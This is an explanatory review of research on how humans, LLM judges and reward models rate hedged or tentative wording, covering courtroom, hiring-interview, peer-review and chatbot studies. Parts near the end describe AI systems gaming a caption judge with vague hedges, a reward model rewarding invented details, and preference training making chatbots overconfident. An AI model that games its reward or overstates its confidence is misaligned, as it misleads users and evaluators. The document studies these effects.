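In the best-known study, *Gender, Language, and Influence* (1990), the psychologist Linda Carli had people with opposing views on an issue discuss it in pairs. Women spoke more tentatively than men in mixed pairs, but not in same-sex ones. (This pattern doesn't appear in Leaper and Robnett's meta-analysis.) Women who spoke tentatively had more influence over men and less over women.

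People choose how to speak in conversation, so the women who spoke tentatively may also have been better at reading their partners. Carli therefore ran a second experiment with scripted recordings, in which a male or female student argued for an unpopular proposal to charge students for using college buses. Men liked the tentative woman more than the assertive one and were more influenced by her, while women reacted the other way. The man's style did not affect his influence or likeability.

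The same style could help or hurt a woman, depending on who was listening. In an average over a mixed audience, the two reactions would partly cancel out, and a researcher might wrongly conclude that style didn't matter.

About two decades later, Bongiorno, Bain and David used a similar design in Australia for *If you're going to be a leader, at least act like it!* and got a different result. In their first study, 167 people read a speech on climate change by a fictional senator. In the second, 66 people listened to a student advocate argue for higher tuition fees. Both men and women liked the tentative woman less than the assertive woman, and were less influenced by her. The tentative man was again no less liked or influential than the assertive man.

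Participants heard both the man and the woman as tentative when they hedged, but judged only the woman more harshly for it. In the first study, participants rated speakers from 1 to 9 on qualities such as dominance and confidence. Assertive speakers averaged 6.46 and tentative speakers 3.39, with no significant difference between male and female speakers.

Bongiorno and colleagues attribute the change since 1990 to changing expectations of women, who once faced disapproval for being assertive and later faced it for not being assertive enough. This is plausible, but the two sets of experiments also differ in country, topic and the speaker's role. The statistical evidence is also not especially strong. The second study had about eight people for each combination of style, speaker and listener, and two of the four main results across both studies only just reached significance ($p = 0.048$).

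These results don't fit easily with the Duke table, where the man also became less convincing. The difference in task may explain this. Listeners have to trust a witness's memory without being able to check it, so signs of doubt matter whoever the witness is. But they can judge an argument for higher tuition fees for themselves. An interview answer about a past project is more like testimony, because the listener has to trust the speaker's memory.

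*Language Style and Sex Bias in the Courtroom* (Wright and Hosman, 1983) also found that the speaker matters. In a simulated courtroom, the witness's sex was related to how credible and attractive participants considered witnesses who used hedges or intensifiers. Unlike in Carli's experiments, the listener's sex made no significant difference.

Status has a similar effect. *Expertise in your midst* (Loyd, Whitson and Thomas-Hunt, 2010) varied an expert's status and speaking style. Listeners liked experts more, had more confidence in them and were more influenced by them when style matched status, with high-status experts using powerful speech and low-status experts using powerless speech. The match seemed to increase influence by making the expert more likeable.

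*The Effects of Powerful and Powerless Speech Styles and Speaker Expertise* (Smith, Siltanen and Hosman, 1998) found that frequent hesitations made a highly expert speaker less persuasive but had no such effect for speakers with low or moderate expertise. Listeners probably expect experts to be fluent and mark down those who aren't.

Advice to "just sound more confident" could therefore hurt some of the people it is meant to help. Loyd and colleagues suggest that experts with low-status characteristics should make sure listeners know about their expertise before adopting a powerful style. That is hard to do in a recorded interview with fixed questions.

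These findings also make it harder to define a style penalty as a single number, because the penalty may depend on who is speaking. An evaluator might deduct nothing for hedges in an anonymous answer but a full point when the answer carries a woman's name. Or it might reward hedges from some speakers and penalise them from others, as Loyd's listeners did. Testing with matched pairs of anonymous answers would not reveal either pattern.

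### How far do the results generalise?

*"Powerful/Powerless" language in court* (Thompson, 2002) challenges the design of the Duke research and its claims about the effects of powerless speech, which other writers on language and law were still citing widely. The Duke experiments have weaknesses that justify some caution. They rest on one witness's testimony about one accident, with one male and one female version. Testing more students would make the averages for those tapes more precise, but it wouldn't show whether another witness would suffer the same penalty. The powerless tapes also ran about two minutes longer than the powerful ones, so boredom could have contributed to the penalty. Participants heard only part of one person's testimony, whereas real jurors hear several witnesses and then debate the verdict.

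This criticism doesn't make it likely that the effect was a fluke. Conley and colleagues found it again when they repeated the experiment with new instructions, and other researchers have found similar drops in credibility with different scripts. The criticism gives more reason to doubt the size of the effect. Reactions to a tape with a powerless feature every four seconds may be a poor guide to how listeners would judge a candidate who says "I think" twice in an answer. A drop of two points on a student's questionnaire also doesn't show that a jury would change its verdict.

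Thompson also argues that linguists who advise the justice system need to define more carefully what they owe the people they advise. The Duke researchers recommended coaching witnesses and suggested that lawyers rely more on the witness whose natural style is closer to the ideal. Coaching that only removes nervous fillers probably does little harm. But a witness coached to say "twenty minutes" instead of "about twenty minutes" claims more precision than their memory supports.

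Most of these experiments used students as participants, which Conley and colleagues acknowledged as a limitation. They thought students were good enough for testing whether style matters at all, but that measuring how much it matters would require participants more like actual jurors.

The choice of listener could matter, because in one experiment from the project law students and undergraduates penalised different speakers for the same style. Lind, Conley and colleagues (1978), in *Social Attributions and Conversation Style in Trial Testimony*, compared 82 undergraduates with 43 law students, who heard a witness give either long answers to a few questions or short answers to many. The law students gave the female witness an average competence rating of 2.40 for long answers and 0.18 for short ones, but showed little difference for the male witness. The undergraduates rated the male witness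 higher for long answers, at 1.58 against −0.29 for short ones.

Recruiters differ from all of these listeners. They hear many candidates, often ask everyone the same questions, and may have a rubric listing what a good answer contains. The Duke students had no rubric, and a question like "To what extent do you feel that the witness was intelligent?" practically asks for a general impression. A rubric would leave less room for such impressions if it awarded marks for identifying the missing database index, but not if it awarded them for "confidence."

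## Do language models mark down hedged and tentative wording?

Most of the language models that researchers have tested give lower scores to hedged wording. The penalty ranges from almost nothing to more than a point on a five-point scale. Much of that variation seems to depend on whether the model has firmer evidence than wording to judge by, such as a correct answer for comparison. Language models learn from human writing, so they could easily have picked up the human tendency to think less of people who hedge.

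### Simulated job interviews

Kharchenko and colleagues came closest to testing automated hiring. They collected 100 interview questions for software engineers from Indeed, Kaggle and Turing.com. Some are technical ("Explain Big-O notation") and others general ("What is your greatest strength as a software engineer?"). Each question has two sample answers, one hedged and one unhedged, which they call "confident".

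It isn't clear who wrote these answers. In one part of the paper, the researchers say they prepared a good answer to each question, had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, produce the variants, and checked those by hand. In another, they call both answers "human-generated". Perhaps people wrote the originals and GPT-4o wrote the variants, which would make both descriptions partly right. The authorship matters because a model rewriting an answer can easily lose or add a detail, and because GPT-4o's imitation of hedging may not match how people hedge.

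Each simulated interview used ten questions picked at random. A model rated the ten hedged answers and made a hiring decision, and did the same separately for the ten confident answers. The researchers ran 20 interviews in each style with each of seven models. The average ratings, from 1 to 5, were:

| Model | Confident | Hedged | Style penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 3.74 | 2.44 | 1.30 |
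| Gemma 2 2B | 3.07 | 2.42 | 0.65 |
| OLMoE 1B-7B | 3.44 | 2.80 | 0.64 |
| Command R+ | 3.25 | 2.65 | 0.60 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.80 | 2.25 | 0.55 |
| Phi-4 | 3.39 | 2.86 | 0.53 |
| DeepSeek-R1 1.5B | 3.24 | 2.83 | 0.41 |

(The published table has 3.89 for Phi-4's confident answers, but this is probably a misprint. A score of 3.39 fits both the overall average and the difference of 0.53 that the researchers give for this model elsewhere.)

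Across the seven models, hedged answers averaged 2.610 and confident answers 3.276, a style penalty of 0.67 points. The paper's abstract describes the hedged ratings as 25.6% lower, which seems to be a mistake. The difference is about 25.5% of the hedged score, but "lower" implies a comparison with the confident score, which gives only 20.3% (0.666 / 3.276). Neither percentage means very much, because the scale starts at 1 instead of 0.

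The models also chose "do not advance" or "advance with reservations" more often for candidates who hedged. This result is hard to interpret because the main text describes the model making the decision itself, but an appendix mentions a function that used a score threshold of 3.0 to decide who advances. All seven hedged averages are below 3.0, and six of the seven confident averages are above it. A threshold of 3.0 would therefore turn a penalty of two thirds of a point into a very large difference in hiring, much larger than a threshold of 2 or 4 would produce.

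The researchers also read the models' stated reasons. Those from Llama 3.3 70B, which had the largest penalty, included praise for the clarity of the answers in 8 of 11 confident interviews and none of the 11 hedged ones. That difference might be a fair comment on style, but hedging also lowered the model's assessment of the candidate's knowledge. Its output described the candidate as having at least a basic technical understanding in 7 of the confident interviews and only 2 of the hedged ones. Similarly, the students who listened to the Duke recordings rated the hedging witness as less intelligent.

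Part of the penalty may come from differences in content. Six of the models gave usable reasons, which included a lack of detail for 60 of 66 hedged interviews and 53 of 66 confident ones. Kharchenko and colleagues infer from these numbers that the two sets of answers were about equally detailed. The numbers could also mean that the hedged answers were slightly less detailed, as in the pair where only the confident candidate mentions task management tools.

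Some of their examples of bias are also unconvincing. Llama 3.1 8B gave a 1 to a candidate who said they try "to take it constructively" when teammates give them feedback, with the explanation that the answer lacked detail. That explanation seems reasonable for a single sentence with no example, and "I try to" is barely a hedge.

Still, all seven models preferred the confident answers, often by a wide margin, so small slips in the pairs probably don't explain the whole difference. But the penalty for a real candidate could be smaller. The hedged answer about strengths has one "I think" in 18 words, or about 56 hedges per 1,000 words, while Arnell counted 20 to 22 per 1,000 in real interviews. Most of these models were also small even in 2025, so an employer would probably use a stronger one.

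### When the judge can check the answer

A year earlier, *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* introduced a benchmark called EMBER. In its first part, the judge sees a question, a reference answer and a chatbot's answer, and has to decide whether the chatbot was right. This part uses 2,000 answers from GPT-4 and Microsoft's New Bing. GPT-4o added weakeners and strengtheners to them, drawn from the 20 of each that chatbots use most, and people edited the results to sound natural. The second part has 823 pairs of answers to instructions, and the judge has to pick the correct one in each pair.

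The researchers measured the effect of these phrases in two ways. Suppose that adding a phrase turns a percentage $a$ of the judge's verdicts from right to wrong and a percentage $b$ from wrong to right. Then:

$$\text{verdict switch rate} = a + b \qquad\qquad \text{change in accuracy} = b - a$$

The verdict switch rate includes changes in both directions, so it can be high even if the judge becomes no less accurate. For example, when both answers contained weakeners, Llama-3-8B changed 22.1% of its verdicts, but its accuracy rose by only 1.9 points. The weakeners made its verdicts erratic without giving either answer much of an advantage.

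On correct answers from GPT-4, by contrast, nearly all of Llama-3-8B's changes were in one direction. Weakeners turned 47.3% of its verdicts from right to wrong and 0.1% from wrong to right. The table shows how often each judge accepted these correct answers, and how often it picked the correct answer from a pair when the incorrect one had no weakener:

| Judge | Accepted, no weakener | Accepted, weakener | Picked, no weakener | Picked, weakener |
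|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 95.0% | 47.8% | 77.0% | 46.8% |
| Llama-3-70B | 94.8% | 91.8% | 88.5% | 72.0% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 82.6% | 77.4% | 77.3% | 58.0% |
| GPT-4-turbo | 86.5% | 88.5% | 92.9% | 86.3% |
| GPT-4o | 92.7% | 73.7% | 93.3% | 88.3% |

The researchers concluded that larger models are less sensitive to these phrases, which is true of the two Llama models. But GPT-4o was one of the strongest models available, and its acceptance rate fell by 19 points. GPT-4-turbo was slightly more likely to accept an answer when it contained a weakener. GPT-4o lost more accuracy when it graded single answers, while Llama-3-70B lost more when it chose between two, so an employer can't assume that a model that judges well in one format will judge well in the other.

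Weakeners raised some judges' accuracy on *incorrect* answers. Llama-3-8B correctly rejected 46.8% of GPT-4's wrong answers without a weakener and 87.2% with one. But with weakeners it also rejected about half of the right answers, so it hadn't become better at spotting mistakes. A test with equal numbers of right and wrong answers would have hidden most of this shift toward rejecting answers.

Adding strengtheners, such as "I am confident that", usually didn't help. Llama-3-8B's acceptance of correct answers fell from 95.0% to 90.1% with them, and most of the judges favored answers with no such phrase. A candidate who replaces "I think" with "I am confident that" might therefore gain less than one who deletes "I think".

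Some of these weakeners express much more doubt than a job candidate normally would. One answer in EMBER begins "I cannot provide a definitive answer, but", which a judge could reasonably take for a refusal. Such wording may partly explain Llama-3-8B's collapse, and it makes the result a poor guide to how a judge would treat a milder hedge like "probably".

People did much better at this task. Nine people graded 100 of the answers, with three assigned to each version. Their accuracy was 87.3% on the neutral answers, 87.3% with strengtheners and 87.0% with weakeners. A sample this small could have missed a penalty of a few points, but a drop like GPT-4o's would have been obvious. Human readers can apparently ignore a hedge when their only job is to check a fact. This is consistent with the courtroom experiments, where listeners had no reference answer and had to give their impression of a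 person.

Newer judges seem to be good at picking the correct answer even when it is hedged. Yin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Can Debias Itself*, took 500 questions from TruthfulQA, a test built around popular misconceptions, and worded the answers as misleadingly as they could. The correct answer used uncertain language ("It is possible that...") and the incorrect one was assertive ("It is definitively established that..."). Claude Opus 4.6 still picked the correct answer 99.0% of the time, Gemma 4 26B 92.8% and gpt-oss-120b 92.4%. For comparison, in EMBER, which used different questions, GPT-4o was right 90.3% of the time and Llama-3-8B 52.2% when the correct answer had a weakener and the incorrect one a strengthener.

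Yin and colleagues don't report how the judges did on neutral versions of the same answers, so their results don't measure a style penalty. But the wording can't have caused more mistakes than each judge made in total, which was five in 500 questions for Claude Opus 4.6, 36 for Gemma and 38 for gpt-oss-120b. Knowing the answers doesn't fully explain Claude's success, because on questions from the same test it was right only 78.8% of the time when the incorrect answers cited invented studies.

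### When the judge has to form an opinion

The same judge can behave very differently when it has no reference answer, as in most interviews. In another experiment with EMBER's phrases, Llama-3-70B compared answers from GPT-4o with answers from the weaker GPT-3.5-turbo. Both answers to a question could be right, or both wrong. The judge preferred GPT-4o's answers 58.6% of the time, but only 22.8% of the time after the researchers added weakeners to them. When it had a reference to check, its acceptance of correct answers had fallen by just 3 points. If two answers are about equally good, even a mild bias against hedging can determine which one the judge prefers.

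The best evidence on whether recent models mark down hedged wording comes from reviews of scientific papers. In *Style over Substance?*, Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) took 504 papers submitted to ICLR 2026, a major AI conference, half of them accepted and half rejected. Claude Opus 5 rewrote each paper in a confident style and in a cautious one, with instructions to leave the scientific content unchanged. The originals had 1.5 hedges per 1,000 words, the confident versions 0.8 and the cautious versions 13.6. The confident versions also had more strengtheners, such as "clearly". Six models then reviewed the papers, one version at a time, and gave each version an overall rating from 1 to 10.

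| Reviewer | Confident version rated higher | Cautious version rated higher | Average, confident | Average, cautious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 20% | 8% | 3.6 | 3.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 40% | 6% | 4.6 | 4.2 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 36% | 27% | 4.7 | 4.5 |
| Gemma 3 | 52% | 9% | 7.2 | 6.7 |
| Qwen3 VL | 36% | 10% | 8.0 | 7.7 |
| GLM-4.7 | 55% | 19% | 6.1 | 5.3 |

All six models rated the confident versions higher on average, and each difference is statistically significant. Claude Sonnet 4.6 still did so when given shorter instructions. But the penalty is small for some models. GPT-5.5 gave both versions the same rating for 72% of the papers, and its averages differ by only about a tenth of a point.

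A small penalty can change many decisions if scores cluster around the pass mark. The researchers counted a rating above 4.5 as an acceptance, and Claude Sonnet 4.6's average rating was close to that cutoff. That model accepted 21.0% of the papers only in their confident version and 2.8% only in their cautious version. Qwen3 VL had a penalty of similar size, but it rated nearly everything around 8, so the style changed its decision on 0.2% of the papers.

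Hedges seem to affect ratings more than strengtheners do. When Macharla Vasu and colleagues added hedges to the confident versions, ratings fell significantly for all three models used in this test (GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash). Removing strengtheners had a smaller effect, significant only for Claude Sonnet 4.6. All six models in the study also rated the cautious versions below the original papers, but only GPT-5.5 and Gemma 3 rated the confident versions above the originals. Most authors who already write plainly would therefore gain little from sounding bolder.

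The rewriting probably changed the content a little. When the researchers demonstrate it on a passage from their own paper, "We therefore evaluate" becomes "We therefore attempt to assess". An attempt may have failed, so a reviewer has some reason to be less impressed. The researchers also used software to check how closely each version matched the original's facts. On a scale where 1 is the best score, the cautious versions scored 0.895 and the confident ones 0.965. Removing all the hedges and strengtheners raised the cautious score only to 0.935, which suggests that Claude Opus 5 changed something else as well.

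The penalty for hedging has probably shrunk since 2024 for questions with a checkable answer, at least in the strongest models. It remains where the judge must form an overall opinion. Claude Sonnet 4.6 marked cautious papers down by 0.4 points on a ten-point scale, a smaller penalty than the 0.67 points on a five-point scale in the interview study, but the papers also hedged far less densely than the interview answers. Neither of the 2026 studies used interviews. Answering a question like "What is your greatest strength?" is judged more like a paper than a fact, so current models may still penalise hedging in interviews.

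### Hedged requests to a chatbot

Tentative wording can also affect people who use a language model as an assistant. In *It's How You Ask*, Van Koevering and Field (2026) tested whether chatbots give different help when people ask tentatively. They took 427 real requests from WildChat, a collection of chatbot conversations: 200 for emails, 200 for job applications and 27 for resignation letters. GPT-4 wrote two versions of each request. One used hedges, tag questions, adjectives like "lovely" and a collective "we", all features that earlier studies associate with women. The other was direct and avoided these features. Four models (GPT-4, Gemma 2, Mistral 7B and a small Llama model) then answered both versions.

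The replies to the tentative requests tended to use shorter words and be easier to read. GPT-4's emails and job applications were also less formal. Van Koevering and Field describe the replies as shorter, but of the twelve combinations of model and document, only GPT-4's emails differed significantly in word count. Mistral's job applications hardly differed, and neither Gemma nor Mistral showed any significant difference for resignation letters, although 27 pairs are too few to rule one out.

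Even the significant differences were mostly small. In a follow-up experiment, job applications written for tentative requests had a US school grade level of about 13.3, against 13.7 for direct requests. For emails the levels were 9.6 and 9.9. Few readers would notice differences of this size.

That follow-up tested whether the models were reacting to the user's apparent gender. The researchers added an instruction to sign off with a common woman's or man's name. The name made no significant difference to any measure of complexity and didn't change the effect of the style. On this evidence, men and women who hedge get the same kind of reply, unlike in the experiments where listeners marked down only tentative women. However, writing an email for someone is a different task from judging them.

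Van Koevering and Field suggest that models may use style as a proxy for gender, but the simpler explanation is that the models respond to the wording itself. The researchers found that the names had no effect on the replies, and that the Llama model seems to store style and gender largely independently. They suggest a link partly because they could detect both in the same early layer of the model. Simple classifiers trained on the model's internal activity identified the style of the request with 98.8% accuracy and the gender of the name with 71.7%.

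A chatbot might also just be mirroring the user's style, for example by answering a casual request casually. The researchers tested this by predicting each property of the reply, such as its readability, from the same property of the request. These predictions accounted for at most 34% of the variation between replies, and often for less than 10%, so the researchers conclude that mirroring can't explain the results.

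This argument is weaker than it looks, because mirroring could explain the whole difference of 0.3 grade levels while explaining very little of the variation in replies. Replies vary for many reasons, including the email's topic, and the difference is a tiny part of that variation. A more useful second test checked whether the effect came from hedges and similar features that the chatbot had copied into its reply. Copying accounted for only part of the effect, and only on some measures. Mirroring clearly doesn't explain the length of the replies, because longer requests got shorter replies. The tentative versions are often much longer than the direct ones, so their length may have mattered more than their hedges.

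The tentative requests were also rather unnatural, and few people of any gender write to a chatbot that way. Three people rated how much each request looked like a real one, from 1 to 5. Real requests averaged 4.37, the direct versions 4.33 and the tentative versions 3.35. In one example, the tentative version of a brief request for help with a sailing instructor's cover letter adds "sort of", "don't you think?" and "don't you agree?" within a few sentences.

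The collective "we" can also change the request. When asked to "compose an email" about a mid-year review, a model wrote one. When the request began "Let's compose an email together", the model first offered to help and proposed a structure, then gave a draft. That is a sensible response to a request to collaborate, but it makes the reply more conversational.

Shorter or plainer replies aren't always worse. Most people would rather get an email about a meeting in simple words. A cover letter may need to be more formal, but an extra half a grade level doesn't obviously make it better. To show that tentative users get worse help, researchers would need to know how recipients reacted to the documents. Van Koevering and Field made a small start by having GPT-4 judge which author seemed more competent in 105 pairs of job applications and resignation letters that it had written itself. It rated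 most pairs as ties. In the rest, it chose the document from the direct request 25 times and the one from the tentative request 11 times.

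## Do reward models penalise uncertainty, and where does the penalty come from?

Reward models penalise expressions of uncertainty, and recent ones do so more consistently than an older one. The usual explanation is that annotators prefer responses without hedges, reward models learn that preference, and chatbots trained on the reward models' scores stop hedging. Some evidence supports each step, but the annotators' preference looks too weak to explain the size of the penalty by itself.

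### A gap of 5.89 points

Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, had a reward model score replies to questions of the form "What is the capital of X?" Each reply was an opening phrase such as "I think it's", apparently without the name of a city. Plain openings got an average reward of 4.03, openings with a strengthener 0.82, and openings with a weakener −1.86. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the gap of 5.89 between plain and weakened replies means:

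$$P(\text{plain preferred to weakened}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-5.89}} \approx 0.997$$

The plain version should beat the version expressing doubt about 99.7% of the time and the strengthened version about 96% of the time. This model therefore gives a lower score for any comment on confidence, with the largest penalty for doubt.

The calculation assumes that the developers trained the model with the Bradley–Terry loss, which is likely but unconfirmed. The page for OpenAssistant's *reward-model-deberta-v3-large-v2* (2023) lists four training datasets, all containing comparisons between responses, but doesn't name the loss. In *Train Code*, robinsongh381, a user of the same site, reports that the link to the training code is dead. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) describes Bradley–Terry as the usual formulation. If OpenAssistant used another loss,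 the model would still rank plain replies highest on average, but the 99.7% figure would mean very little.

Converting an average gap into a percentage is also risky. Suppose half the pairs had a gap of 11.78 and the other half had no gap. The average would still be 5.89, but the formula would give the plain version a win rate of only 75%.

The bigger problem is that "I think it's" stops before giving an answer. A reward model trained on complete responses has probably seen few replies like this, so its scores for them may be weak evidence of how it treats a hedge in a finished sentence.

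### Whole answers and newer models

In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested complete answers on OpenAssistant's reward model and four models near the top of a leading reward model benchmark. The questions came from four datasets of mathematics, reasoning and general knowledge. Plain answers began "The answer is...", and hedged ones began "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is..."

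The researchers first measured how often each model scored the correct answer above an incorrect one, and how far this accuracy fell when only the correct answer contained a hedge. They also compared plain and hedged versions of the same correct answer. The table shows the fall in accuracy averaged over all four datasets, and its other columns are for MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects.

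| Reward model | Fall in accuracy (points) | Plain version preferred, when the model ranks the unhedged answers correctly | Plain version preferred, when it ranks them wrongly |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant DeBERTa | 9.4 | 64.1% | 48.6% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 30.6 | 99.5% | 95.4% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 23.1 | 99.8% | 98.7% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 22.6 | 95.8% | 82.3% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 27.1 | 99.7% | 98.6% |

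OpenAssistant's model preferred the plain version far less often than the 99.7% reported by Zhou and colleagues. The questions and hedges were different, but the result is still a good reason not to apply the 99.7% figure to ordinary answers.

The newer models, however, preferred the plain version almost every time. This may not be a fault, since there is some reason to score a direct answer higher when the model can identify it as correct. Fein and colleagues argue that a reward model capable of the task should rank a plain correct answer first, followed by a hedged correct answer, a hedged wrong answer and a plain wrong answer.

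The penalty in the last column is harder to defend. In those cases, the reward model had scored the correct answer below a wrong one, so the answer was doubtful by the model's own scoring, but it still gave a higher score to the version that expressed no doubt. The penalty also led to mistakes. On the mathematics questions, Skywork-Llama-8B scored a hedged correct answer above a plain wrong one only 26.5% of the time, well below the 50% expected by chance.

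OpenAssistant's model lost the least accuracy when correct answers were hedged, partly because its accuracy was already near chance. It averaged about 40% with the hedge, which implies about 50% without it.

The size of the penalty also depends on the questions. On PlausibleQA, a dataset with especially believable wrong answers, AllenAI's model correctly scored the hedged version of a wrong answer higher than the unhedged version 62.6% of the time, compared with 5.6% on the mathematics questions. The hedge was stronger than "I think" alone, which might be penalised less.

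Reward models respond to confidence expressed in numbers as well as in words. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) took responses from a benchmark and added a line stating the writer's confidence on a scale from 0 to 10. One copy of each response got a random number from 7 to 10 and the other a number from 0 to 3. The copies were otherwise identical. Both models in the main test consistently preferred the copy with the higher number, whether the benchmark counted the response as good or bad.

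A preference for high confidence would be useful if it appeared only when the answer was right. Fein and colleagues tested this with the labels "low", "medium" and "high". The correlation between the label a reward model preferred and whether that model had picked the right answer was 0.35 for the best model and practically zero for OpenAssistant's. *BiasReducer* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, September 2026) still listed confidence among the superficial attributes that reward models can favour, although its benchmark scores don't separate confidence from length and other attributes.

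### Do annotators reject uncertain texts?

Zhou and colleagues looked for the source of the penalty in the four datasets used to train OpenAssistant's model. Weakeners appeared in 5.02% of the texts that annotators rejected and 4.47% of those they chose. Strengtheners were also slightly more common in rejected texts, at 2.95% against 2.72%. In direct comparisons, annotators chose texts with weakeners 9% less often than plain texts and 8% less often than texts with strengtheners. The researchers concluded that annotators are biased against uncertainty rather than in favour of certainty.

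These aren't matched pairs, though, so the texts with weakeners may have been worse in other ways. In the same paper, Zhou and colleagues asked nine chatbots to answer exam questions and express their confidence. Answers with weakeners were right 32% of the time, and answers with strengtheners 53%. If the texts in the preference data followed a similar pattern, an annotator who cared only about correctness would also have rejected hedged texts more often.

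The people who graded answers for EMBER ignored weakeners, but they could check each answer against a reference. An annotator usually has to decide which of two responses is better overall. Without a reference, a hedge helps the annotator judge whether to trust a response, and a response that leaves the reader to look up the answer is arguably less helpful even if it's correct.

Zhou and colleagues tested how much people rely on how confident an AI system sounds when they have nothing else to go on. They showed 25 people difficult questions about capital cities and only the opening words of the system's reply. Participants could rely on the answer or decide to look it up. They relied on 86% of plain openings, 89% of those with strengtheners and fewer than 10% of those with weakeners. They relied on "I think it's" 44% of the time, much more often than on most weakeners, and on "I'm not sure,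 maybe it's" 4% of the time.

Relying on hedges can be sensible. In another version of the game, wrong answers came with weakeners and right answers with strengtheners, and participants found out after each round whether the answer was right. They made the right choice 97% of the time. So the annotators may have been responding reasonably to incomplete information, and the reward model then learns their reaction as a general rule about wording.

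### From a small preference to a large penalty

The annotators' preference for plain texts over weakened ones is much smaller than the gap of 5.89 that Zhou and colleagues measured in the reward model's scores. If "9% less often" means that plain texts won 54.5% of comparisons with weakened texts, a gap of only $\ln(54.5/45.5) \approx 0.18$ would reproduce the annotators' preference in a Bradley–Terry model. If it means that they won 59%, the gap would be about 0.36.

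Some of the discrepancy probably comes from the test. A weakener is a small part of a long response, but in the capital-city test it was nearly the whole reply. The reward model may also have learned that responses which open with "I cannot provide a definitive answer" tend not to give one. Annotators may also dislike hedges more than the raw figures suggest, if the hedged texts were better in other respects. Only an experiment in which annotators compared matched pairs would settle this, and Zhou and colleagues didn't run one.

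The next step, from reward model to chatbot, is easier to explain. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, give the standard formula for what this kind of training aims at:

$$\pi_r(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\big(\beta\, r(x,y)\big)$$

Here $\pi_{\text{base}}$ is the probability that the original model gives response $y$ to prompt $x$, $\pi_r$ is the probability after training, and $r$ is the reward. $\beta$ sets the weight training gives to reward relative to staying close to the original model. Suppose a chatbot is equally likely to give a plain and a hedged version of an answer, and the plain version scores 2 points higher. After training, the chatbot would hedge about 12% of the time with $\beta = 1$ and about 2% of the time with $\beta = 2$. Training can therefore nearly eliminate hedging even when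 the penalty is moderate and no annotator asked for that.

Real chatbots mostly fit this account. Zhou and colleagues compared three versions of GPT-3: the base model, one trained on examples of instructions and responses, and one trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which uses a reward model. When asked to express their confidence, the first two produced more weakeners than strengtheners, while the RLHF version produced more strengtheners. Meta's Llama 2 models showed the same change between the base and chat versions, but the chat versions had gone through both kinds of training, so we can't tell which kind caused it.

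Two of the smaller chatbots in the paper, Llama 2 7B and Claude Instant, were exceptions and used more weakeners than strengtheners. When the chatbots weren't asked about confidence, only about 5% of their answers contained any marker of it, so most answers were plain statements. Readers relied on plain statements almost as often as on those with strengtheners.

Leng and colleagues compared two other pairs of models before and after preference training, with similar results. The earlier versions gave their answers on a common-sense test a wide range of confidence scores, while the later ones gave mostly high scores. One of the later models was trained directly on preference comparisons, without a separate reward model, so removing the reward model wouldn't necessarily remove the problem. Chatbots became better calibrated when Leng and colleagues retrained the reward model and left the prompts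 the same, which is the best evidence that rewards cause overconfidence.

### Other places a penalty can come from

Besides annotators, the penalty could also come from the language model that developers build a reward model from. Christian and colleagues showed that some of the original model's values survive. They gave ten reward models questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and had each model score every item in its vocabulary as a possible answer. Compared with each other, models built on Meta's Llama favoured words about individual achievement, such as "success", and models built on Google's Gemma favoured words about relationships, such as "friends". An earlier test used two models that one developer had trained on the same preference data, one built on Gemma and one on Llama. The Gemma version gave its top scores to variations of "Love" and the Llama version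 to variations of "Freedom".

The base models showed the same difference in the probabilities they gave to these words. Christian and colleagues then trained their own pairs of reward models with identical data and settings. With about 77,000 comparisons, the difference between the Llama and Gemma reward models shrank during the first third of training and then stopped shrinking. Roughly 100,000 comparisons mostly removed it. Reward models built on Alibaba's Qwen still differed from the other two after that many comparisons. Another developer's Llama and Gemma reward models differed after more than 630,000, though their training method may have helped preserve the difference.

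Christian and colleagues didn't test hedging, and Llama's preference for "success" as an answer is very different from a preference for assertive phrasing. The three Skywork models in the table above offer a rough check on whether the base model affects the penalty, since they share a training procedure but have different base models. The penalty was 23.1 points for the larger Qwen model, 27.1 for the Llama model of the same size, and 30.6 for the smaller Qwen model, so size made more difference here than the choice between Qwen and Llama.

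Pretraining also probably doesn't account for the whole penalty, because the base models Zhou and colleagues tested used weakeners more than strengtheners. A model that readily hedges could still give hedged text low scores after further training as a reward model, but there's no obvious reason to expect it.

Developers sometimes add a penalty on purpose. *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026), a method for training models to describe images, counts words such as "perhaps", "seems" and "might" in each caption. It allows some hedges without penalty, more in longer captions, and multiplies the reward by about 0.905 for each hedge beyond that allowance. Five excess hedges therefore reduce the reward by 39%. The penalty is meant to stop models from gaming the judge, since a caption that describes a dog as "possibly brown" is hard to mark wrong. This is a legitimate worry, but the rule applies the same penalty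 when the photograph is too dark to show the dog's colour.

### Why an automated search can miss the penalty

The studies above tested for a bias that the researchers already suspected. *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases* (Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy, 2026) searches for biases without naming them in advance. A language model sees a set of responses with their rewards and suggests features that the high-scoring ones share. Other language models then rewrite responses to add or remove each suggested feature while changing as little else as possible. The method keeps the features that raise the reward but make the response worse according to an LLM judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5. It then generates variations on the most promising features and repeats the process.

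In a test of Skywork-Llama-8B on 20 topics of conversation, 10 of the 17 candidate biases that reached the final stage were statistically significant for both the reward model and the judge. The reward model often gave higher scores to responses with extra spaces between the words. When users asked about plausible events that had never happened, adding false details also raised the reward by 2.52 points on average, while the judge preferred the invented version only 16% of the time.

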